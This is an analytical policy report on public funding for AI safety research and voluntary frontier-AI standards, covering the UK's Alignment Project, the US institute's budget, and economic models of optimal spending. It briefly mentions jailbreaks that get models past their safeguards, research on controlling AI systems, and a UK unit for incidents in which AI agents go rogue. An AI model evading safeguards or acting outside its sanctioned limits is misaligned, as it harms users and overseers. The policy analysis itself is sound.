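# Government funding for AI safety research and voluntary industry standards as near-term AI policy

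## What the two measures are and how they can be judged

Government funding for AI safety research and voluntary industry standards are two policies on advanced artificial intelligence that a government can adopt without first passing a law on it. AI safety research is the study of how to measure, prevent or limit serious harm from AI systems. It covers testing what a model can do, protecting models from theft, preventing misuse, and alignment, which means making an AI system act as people intend. A voluntary standard is any rule of conduct that a developer accepts without being legally required to. Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

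A government can fund safety research by paying its own staff to do it or by giving out grants, contracts or computing time. The UK does both through its AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. In July 2025 the institute launched a grant fund, the Alignment Project, with a little over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, with 60 projects funded in the first round. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. One went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning. Another grant pays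 for economists at Yale and MIT to apply the theory of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems. The fund also includes private money. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, are an example of a voluntary standard. According to a summary by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the signatories promised to manage risks effectively, to hold themselves accountable for developing and deploying their systems safely, and to be transparent to outsiders, including governments. No authority can fine a company that breaks these promises.

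### The rest of the portfolio

Both measures belong to a wider set of policy tools that a government can use together. Binding regulation sets rules in law, and a public authority can penalise breaches. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) treats the European Union's AI Act as the clear counter-example to the voluntary approach of several other jurisdictions. Liability rules let people sue the company responsible after they have been harmed. Export controls restrict who may buy or use advanced chips. Treaties bind states to one another and require negotiation and usually domestic ratification.

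Export controls are another measure that a government can use quickly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department, without waiting for Congress, issued an interim rule against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Unlike a research grant or a pledge, an export rule compels the companies it covers to comply.

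The tools also affect one another. A court deciding whether a company took "reasonable care" needs some idea of what careful companies do, and CSET points out that agreed best practices can supply it. A law that requires developers to test their models depends on the quality of the tests, which come from research. It is therefore more useful to compare a portfolio of policies that includes funding or standards with the same portfolio without them than to ask whether either would be enough to manage AI risk if a government did nothing else.

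### Three kinds of voluntary standard

"Voluntary standard" covers arrangements that differ a good deal in who writes the text and who can change it.

Pledges to governments are shared texts that several companies sign, usually after talks with officials. The White House obtained a set in July 2023, the Seoul summit produced another, and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Canada has a code of conduct for generative AI that covers areas including safety, fairness, human oversight and robustness. Such pledges can come together quickly because few people take part, but this also draws criticism. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that officials and executives negotiated the 2023 commitments without public deliberation or authorisation from the legislature.

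Company safety frameworks are policies that AI developers write for themselves. Each one lists the dangerous capabilities that the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, having developed it with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). OpenAI's covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself. The writer Holden Karnofsky described the common structure as "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place. For example, if tests showed that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the framework would oblige the company to have particular safeguards working before release. This structure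 appeals partly because people who disagree about whether such a model is two years away or twenty can still agree on the rule.

However, the company owes this obligation to itself. Anthropic revised its framework in May 2025 in ways that some outsiders thought weakened it, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* observes that no external body could object or demand a justification.

Technical standards are published specifications of how to do a particular job, such as testing a model or securing it against theft. A standards body or a government institute writes them with industry, and any company may adopt them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a broad standard, the AI Risk Management Framework, in 2023. Detailed standards for frontier models are much less mature. CSET wants the US government AI institute to build agreement on five matters, including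 how to identify risks, which risks are intolerable, and how to evaluate capabilities. That institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

AI agents are systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that no standard process yet exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for a task like booking a flight. Older tests check only whether the final booking is correct. An agent could pass such a test despite making a serious mistake on the way, so a tester has to examine every step. Until a technical standard specifies how to do that, two companies can both promise to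 test their agents thoroughly and mean quite different things.

### Why these measures count as near-term

Neither measure needs a new statute. CSET, writing about the United States, warned that comprehensive legislation might be years away and argued that agencies could carry out many lighter measures with their existing powers and resources. LawAI argued in *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* that a full licensing regime for AI hardware and models would probably need substantial new legislation, so oversight in the meantime has to rest on existing authority. Research funding does need legislators' approval, but they already vote on budgets every year. The UK government announced a further £120 million for AISI in October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, as part of an ordinary annual budget.

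The case for acting quickly rests on the pace of the technology. The best-known measure of that pace is METR's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert working time, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability, commonly 50%. METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year and about a hundredfold over a two-year US Congress.

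This probably overstates how fast useful capability grows, because tests of this kind favour tasks with a clear right answer, and real work is messier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own staff's work. He found that the length of task that agents could reliably complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. Even so, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. These figures deserve some caution because OpenAI is reporting on its own products, but most legislatures would also struggle to keep up with a doubling in seven months. At the end of November 2026, the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier AI, was still rewriting it.

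A near-term measure can start soon but may not produce results soon. The Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch to make its first grants. On METR's trend, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would have grown almost fourfold in that time, before the grantees had produced any results.

Measures that are easy to start can also be easy to stop. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026), the UK government promised a second round of Alignment Project grants that summer. AISI later said on the fund's page that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants. Companies can also drop commitments in their frameworks without a legislature repealing anything, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

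### Four ideas from economics

Arguments about both measures lean on a few economic terms.

Much safety research is a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and its producer cannot easily keep it from people who have not paid. For example, AISI wrote Inspect, a software framework for testing AI models, and released it for anyone to use. METR (2026) calls it widely adopted, and one laboratory's use of it does not limit another's.

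A spillover is an effect on people who had no part in the decision. British taxpayers paid for Inspect, so its benefit to foreign testers is a positive spillover. Spillovers can also be harmful, as when a company releases a model that helps criminals break into the systems of firms that never bought it.

Free riding means enjoying a benefit while leaving others to provide it, and both governments and companies can do it. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's budget at about £66 million a year and the US institute's at $10 million, yet American companies and officials can read whatever AISI publishes. Among companies, a developer that delays a model for safety reasons bears all the losses from the delay, while everyone benefits from the lower risk, including the rival that did not wait. When Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, it cited collective action problems, situations in which all would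 be better off if everyone held back but each does better by going ahead. A voluntary standard carries no penalty for going ahead, though reputation, customers or the prospect of regulation may discourage it somewhat.

The counterfactual effect of a measure is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. It is usually smaller than the visible effect and much harder to establish. The UK's Alignment Project opened with more money than Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had spent on technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year, which Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated at about $12 million. The project's counterfactual effect may be smaller than its size suggests, because some of the 60 winners might have found money elsewhere, and OpenAI might have spent its £5.6 million on safety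 in any case. Similarly, a company that pledges to run tests it already runs does not change its testing, though the pledge may make it a little more awkward to stop.

### Three questions for judging them

Each measure can be judged by whether it can be done soon, how much it directly reduces risk, and whether it makes good law more or less likely.

Dates and budgets largely show how quickly a measure works, if one counts the time to a usable result as well as the time to an announcement. Direct risk reduction is harder to judge. Nobody has yet observed the worst harms at issue, so there is no accident rate to track. The evidence has to come from intermediate signs, such as whether a test found a flaw that the developer then fixed, or whether a company held back a model it would otherwise have released.

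Codification turns a practice that companies follow voluntarily into a legal duty. Forestalling is voluntary action by companies that lowers the demand for law. It differs from federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter, although the two often come up in the same political fights. The word "good" also matters in the question about law, since a legislature can act quickly and badly. CSET argues for working out best practices first because the work yields information for later rules. For example, it might turn out that a legal threshold for intolerable risk is workable, or that no one can build a model that resists jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) as well as a rule would require.

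A measure can do badly on one question and well on another. For example, company frameworks did not hold Anthropic to its pause commitment, but according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, they have informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York.

People who disagree about the two measures mostly disagree about that last question. President Trump is the most prominent supporter of the view that voluntary action is enough for now. He told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though even the accord he signed says that codification may eventually make sense. Karnofsky sees voluntary commitments as prototypes for regulation, and CSET also expects them to inform later rules. OpenAI wants the law to require at least that AI companies report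 publicly on how far AI is speeding up the development of its successors. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that letting companies police their own models, while leaving the government's part in testing unclear, weakens independent checks. Some critics go further and argue that self-policing displaces law because legislators feel less need to act. Toh's criticism doesn't depend on that further claim, which is about what legislators would otherwise have done.

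## Why governments might pay for safety research, and how much

The economic case for public funding is that frontier developers do less safety research than would be worthwhile for society as a whole, partly because some of the benefits go to others. Suppose a better test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $4 million to each of five developers. The test would be worth $20 million to the industry, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $6 million, so each has a reason to wait for another to develop it. A developer could keep the test secret, but that would only stop the others from benefiting and make its results harder for outsiders to check.

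Developers also escape much of the harm that the research would prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many AI harms fall on third parties. For example, the victim of an AI-generated intimate image suffers harm that the maker of the image generator does not.

Developers also don't account for the full danger of catastrophes that would hurt them too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing developers, where a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy the business of all three. Each developer counts only the danger that its speed creates for its own business, and ignores the danger to the other two and to the public. Gan holds safety effort fixed and studies speed, but the same reasoning applies to a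 company deciding how much to spend on safety.

### Research that firms would fund anyway

The argument is much weaker for safety work that makes a product better. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of competing travel agencies that use a chatbot built on another company's language model. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay for extra training to prevent it. In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on such training than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with lower accident costs can take sales from its rivals.

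The company that supplies the language model may still spend too little on safety, because it negotiates its fees with the agencies and keeps only part of the value its safety work creates. Tsoy limits these results to everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks. Customers can punish a supplier whose chatbot keeps making mistakes, but they have no comparable way to punish it for a disaster that has not happened yet.

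The case for public funding is therefore strongest for work that any developer could use but none can easily sell, such as shared test methods and basic alignment research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that such exploratory research has large fixed costs, which someone must pay before knowing whether it will produce anything useful. Economists find that spillovers are more common for intangible assets, such as algorithms, than for other assets, and safety research produces mostly intangible assets. This is a good reason to suspect that safety research is underfunded, but it doesn't show by how much.

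### Jones's model of optimal spending

The best-known attempt to estimate the right amount is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

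In the model, a typical person has an income y and divides it between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk from AI. At the end of a period lasting T years, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, V is the value of the rest of life after the danger has passed, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. Spending more means consuming less today in return for a better chance of being alive to enjoy V. The best choice is the point where the last dollar does equal good in either use:

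u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

The left side is the satisfaction that a further dollar of consumption would bring, and the right side is the value of the risk reduction that the dollar would buy. Multiplying both sides by x, dividing by u′(c) × c, and writing s for the share of income spent on mitigation gives

s / (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life.

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the discounted value of life, expressed as a multiple of current consumption.

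Jones first calculates this with deliberately low numbers. He assumes a 1% risk over two decades and an elasticity of 0.01, so that 1% more spending would lower the risk to 0.9999%. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times annual consumption per person, which was $56,000 in 2023. Multiplying the three numbers (0.01 × 1% × 180) gives 1.8% of GDP. In a January 2025 draft, Jones called spending at least this much "likely optimal". He softened this to "could be optimal" in the March version hosted by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER).

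The full model replaces the guessed elasticity with a formula for how spending lowers the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

Jones sets δ₀, the risk with no spending, at 1%. He sets φ, the fraction of this risk that spending can remove, at one half, so even unlimited spending would leave a risk of 0.5%. N is the number of people, and α determines how quickly their combined spending removes the reducible part. Jones chooses α so that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that part, taking the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would remove half of the remaining reducible risk. He also assumes that the danger arrives after ten years and that people discount the future by 1% a year, and he gives no weight to future generations.

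With these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the optimum is 8.3%. Both figures appear in the January draft and are unchanged in the NBER version. They are far above the rough 1.8% because the formula implies an elasticity of 0.275 at the baseline optimum, where the rough calculation used 0.01. The March version also includes these results for other assumptions:

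| Assumption changed | Optimal spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains, % |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Only 20% of the risk is reducible | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the reducible risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the reducible risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
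| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, again the same in both versions. Optimal spending was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and exactly zero in 33%. When he allowed an initial risk of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

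The best budget is zero when even the first dollar does too little good. Jones approximates this condition as ξ × T × WTP < 1, where ξ is the fraction of the reducible risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years, and WTP is what people would pay to remove all of the reducible risk, as a share of a year's GDP. The baseline values are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, which multiply to 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the reducible share of the risk were five times smaller, or spending five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1%.

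### A problem with the annual figures

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of life that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 at today's incomes and lower their risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000.

The mismatch seems to come from the units. The model's period lasts ten years, so the cost is ten years of lower consumption, but the value of life is a multiple of one year's consumption. If both are measured over ten years, the value-of-life term is a tenth as large and the product in the zero-spending condition falls from 3 to 0.3, so the baseline optimum would be to spend nothing. The rough figure of 1.8% would then mean 1.8% of a single year's GDP, spent once.

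Even with the units corrected, some spending would still be worthwhile at an initial risk of 5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But the conclusion is much more sensitive to the inputs than the simulations suggest, so the published figures give little support to any particular budget, including the $100 billion a year that Jones described in August 2025 as straightforward to justify.

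A simpler question for a government is how much a programme would have to achieve to be worth its cost. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A programme costing $1 billion would therefore have to lower the probability of extinction by about one in 3.4 million to break even, counting only American lives. Jones's baseline formula implies that $1 billion would lower it by roughly one in nine million, which is not enough.

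The answer then depends on how effective the money is, which Jones assumes rather than estimates. In his formula, the first billion dollars is hardly more productive than the hundredth. The first billion may do far more in a young field, because it would pay for the most promising work that nobody has funded yet. It's also possible that no amount of money will solve the hard problems of alignment.

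Safety research looks less promising in Gan's model if the race continues. The model starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe when developers race at full speed, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Developers put 5% of their computing power into safety research. A rule raising that share to 25% for every developer would lower the risk to 53.6%, whereas a common limit on computing power for capability research would lower it to 4.1%. This is partly because the model assumes diminishing returns, with five times the computing power for safety research producing knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. The scenario is stylised, but it shows how a large increase in safety research could still leave most of the danger in place.

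### Who should pay

Jones's typical person stands in for a whole society, so the model doesn't show who should pay. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly but doubts that governments will. A government that buys vaccines can give them to its own citizens first, but if it pays for research that prevents human extinction, every other country benefits equally and can free-ride.

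Chevalier tests this with asteroids, which also threaten everyone. She estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion to lower the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population over ten years by about 12 in a million. That implies a value of roughly $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million implied by Jones's approach. Europe spends about half as much per head as America, and other countries contribute very little. Only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought that NASA should stay out of asteroid defence, so public opposition does not explain the low figure. Chevalier notes that the 2026 US budgets maintained spending on asteroids but cut it on AI risk.

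Asteroid spending is an imperfect guide because Chevalier's calculation assumes that each dollar reduced the risk equally, but a tenfold gap is still large. Jones calculates what would be worth paying if people valued survival as they do when they buy safer cars, and governments have not behaved as if people value it that way.

Money for safety research could also come from AI companies. Jones raises the idea of taxing GPUs, the chips developers use to train their models, and spending the revenue on safety research. This would place the cost on the companies that create the risk, and it might also slow them a little. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes compulsory insurance through an insurer that the AI companies own jointly. The insurer would have to pay for accidents at any of them, so it would gain from research that made them all safer. Both ideas would probably need legislation,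 which makes them slower than an ordinary grant.

### Current spending and the size of the field

Nobody seems to have a reliable total for what the world spends on AI safety research. Companies rarely publish their safety budgets separately, and much of the work also improves their products. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He suggested at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. The US institute's $10 million budget is about one thirty-thousandth of that.

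According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI-related contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. Even if all of it had gone to safety, the annual average would have been about half a percent of Jones's lower figure for safety spending. American private investment in AI for all purposes was $285.9 billion in 2025, which is also less than Jones's lower figure.

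A field this small could not absorb such a sum quickly. At $1 million a year for each researcher, including computing power, $310 billion would pay for 310,000 people. The UK's Alignment Project funded fewer than one in ten applications, so there is probably room for much more money at that scale, depending on the quality of the rejected proposals. But to spend hundreds of billions, governments would first have to train most of the people they wanted to employ. Jones's model leaves this out, since a dollar spent in the first year reduces the risk as much as one spent in the tenth.

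### Whether public money displaces private money

Governments could pay for work that companies would otherwise have funded, which economists call crowding out. The best evidence on this comes from research and development outside AI safety. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) found that a 10% increase in government-funded research instead led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm. They used data on French firms and on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

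Governments may choose to fund industries that are already growing, so a simple correlation would not have shown that public research raises private research. Moretti and colleagues therefore used predicted changes in defence research, which are less likely to follow an industry's commercial prospects. They also found that public research in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad. This somewhat weakens the worry about free riding, since firms in other countries may respond by doing more research of their own.

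It is less clear that the result carries over to AI safety. Companies can often turn the knowledge they gain from a defence contract into products, whereas a better test for dangerous capabilities may only give them more work. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project looks like private money following public money, though it is unclear whether OpenAI would have funded similar research anyway. A government can reduce the risk of displacing private spending by not funding the kind of reliability work that Tsoy's travel agencies would pay for themselves.

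### Whether safety research speeds up capabilities

Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the highly rated ones. Tsoy lists it among methods for making models refuse harmful requests and avoid toxic language. The same training makes a model better at following instructions, which is a large part of what customers pay for. If public money produces more techniques like this, it could help developers reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

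The finding on crowding in somewhat strengthens this worry. Extra private research is welcome if it is about safety, but a grant might also draw companies into research that advances capabilities. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is a factor of ten), a discussion of Jones's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant worried that $100 billion a year could do more harm than good, citing as evidence that many people who work on AI risk already accuse one another of making it worse.

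The size of this effect is uncertain and probably differs a great deal between projects. Research on protecting a model from theft, or on detecting whether it can help with a cyberattack, gives a developer few ways to build a stronger model compared with a new method for making models follow complicated instructions. Private investors already put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into AI, so a grant programme of a few tens of millions would have to produce an unusually important discovery to change the pace of development. The worry is therefore more serious for budgets of the size Jones discusses than for present ones.

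Safety progress could also make it easier for developers to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies whose technology becomes more dangerous the further it gets ahead of safety research. Faster safety progress makes it more likely that both companies will hold back out of self-interest, but they might still race even if safety advances almost as fast as they can advance their technology.

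### Whether the risk estimates are too weak to use

The probability of extinction from AI is a matter of judgement because there are no past cases from which to calculate it. In *I think we will be ok*, a response to the conference where Jones presented his work, the economist Gans is sceptical that superintelligent AI is likely to kill everyone. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% or lower would spend nothing under Jones's original baseline.

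Other parts of the calculation are just as uncertain. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how large a risk of immediate extinction a well-meaning planner would accept in return for much faster economic growth. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept a risk of about 0.28% if extra consumption loses its value fairly quickly as people grow richer, and about 45% if it loses its value more slowly. Economists dispute how quickly this happens, and that one parameter changes the result by a factor of 160. Growiec and Prettner prefer the lower figure and conclude that the world is underinvesting in safety, but they advise caution because economists have rarely applied these methods to extinction.

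Uncertainty of this kind does not mean that the right budget is zero. A government that spends nothing is also relying on an estimate that the risk is negligible or that research cannot reduce it. Some of the research would narrow the uncertainty, since testing what models can do is one of the few ways to learn how dangerous they are. The break-even calculation also helps, because it requires an estimate of how much one programme would change the risk, rather than a guess about the total risk. But nobody can observe a change of one in 3.4 million, so supporters of almost any programme could claim that it achieves this.

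Modest budgets can be justified without appealing to extinction risk. Safety research also covers smaller-scale misuse and accidents, whose harms are easier to imagine and count. If a life is valued at $10 million, a programme costing $10 million a year would be worth its cost if it prevented one death a year on average.

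## How public money is spent on safety research and what it has produced

Governments fund AI safety research mainly by running their own institutes, giving grants to outside researchers, and paying research agencies to pursue a particular technical goal. The UK does all three on a large enough scale to trace the spending from budget to results. The United States has a much smaller institute, although most frontier developers are American.

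### The UK and US institutes

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry in charge of AI policy. Mint reports that the institute received £240 million in 2025. Its annual budget is about £66 million, so the money probably covers several years. The institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

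The further £120 million AISI received in the October 2026 Budget will fund testing, research and the development of technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement does not specify a period for the funding. It would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one.

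The same Budget put more money into defending the country against AI-enabled threats than into AISI. It included £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative and, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Some of this money will fund AI safety research, but much of it will go to disease surveillance, medical countermeasures and ordinary cyber defence. Adding it all to AISI's budget would overstate what the UK spends on studying AI systems.

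CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The money came from $55 million that Congress set aside for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* gives the sum as "up to $10 million", so Congress did not guarantee the full amount.

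Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's resources in 2026 at about $15 million, because a $10 million loan from a federal technology modernisation fund, spread over two years, supplements its $10 million budget. Published comparisons with the UK differ because the Associated Press counts only the budget, which it puts at about one-eighth of AISI's, whereas Transformer includes the loan and says that AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

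The gap goes back to at least 2024, when the United States had announced less money for its institute than the UK, the EU, Canada or Singapore had for theirs, according to *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. These were start-up budgets covering different periods, and the group conceded that the American figure looked middling once the budgets were converted to annual sums. Since then the UK has added to its institute's funding, while the American appropriation has stayed the same.

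### How CAISSI stopped publishing

CAISI has also had three leaders since April 2026. The first, Collin Burns, had been a researcher at Anthropic, and the White House asked him to resign within days. Some officials thought the request stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then became acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

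The institute's public work shrank over the same months. In May, the Commerce Department removed from its website a description of CAISSI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the institute to stop publishing its assessments while the administration implemented a new executive order. Staff continued to test models and share the results within the government. Five months later, the Associated Press reported that the institute was still not publishing its research.

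In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

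In June the government placed export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and CAISI seems to have tested them only days earlier. Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among senior advisers and cabinet members. An institute whose leaders worked beside those advisers might have had more influence, and possibly a larger budget. There is also good reason to keep some test results secret, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack.

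However, an institute could maintain this kind of secrecy and still publish some results, such as overall scores without the methods. Without any published results, customers can't use the tests to choose a safer model. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might also alter or mute findings to please the industry. Outsiders would find this hard to detect without the original results to compare with the official account.

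### H.R. 9363

A bill in Congress, H.R. 9363, would establish the institute in law, making it harder for an administration to abolish. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that it would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2032. The six-year total of $120 million is less than the £120 million (about $160 million) that the UK added to AISI in one Budget. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of a spending bill, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for CAISSI.

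Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called $20 million insufficient for the responsibilities the bill would give the institute. He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the institute needed. In July he told a hearing that the institute probably needed close to $100 million a year, and Kratsios agreed that it needed more money. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

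Even if both parties wanted more money, a House rule kept the figure at $20 million, according to Transformer. The rule stops such bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISSI. Transformer's account differs slightly from those of Roll Call and FedScoop, because its sources said the rule had stopped larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them.

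Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the government institute could do roughly what it already does, a little better and on a slightly larger scale. The bill would not make companies submit their models or act on the results. Legal status could still help the institute recruit, since researchers may hesitate to leave secure jobs for an office the next administration might close.

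### How a grant round works

Grants let a government draw on people who would never join its staff, including academics from fields new to AI. AISI's Alignment Project accepted proposals from universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams anywhere in the world, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* (2025). It invited ideas from subjects such as cryptography, cognitive science and computational complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for any computer to solve.

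Applications opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September. Applicants first sent an expression of interest with only a rough cost estimate. UK AISI planned to tell them the result a week after the deadline. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full application with help from a research sponsor at the institute, and AISI planned to decide by 19 November.

Assessing more than 800 applications in a week would have meant judging about 160 each working day, unless staff began before the deadline. A first stage this quick could screen out unsuitable proposals, but it may also have decided the outcome for most applicants on the basis of a short form. The second stage was much more thorough. A sponsor can help a cryptographer, for example, to see which parts of alignment a proof might apply to. But the institute then judges proposals it helped to write, so a polished application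 may partly reflect a good sponsor.

The UK government announced the first awards on 20 February 2026, three months after the planned decision date. The 60 projects received an average of about £450,000, enough to pay a small team for a year or two. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, the fund pays all eligible research costs to the researcher's host organisation. Recipients can also get cloud computing and credits for commercial models, and private investors may back projects that could become businesses.

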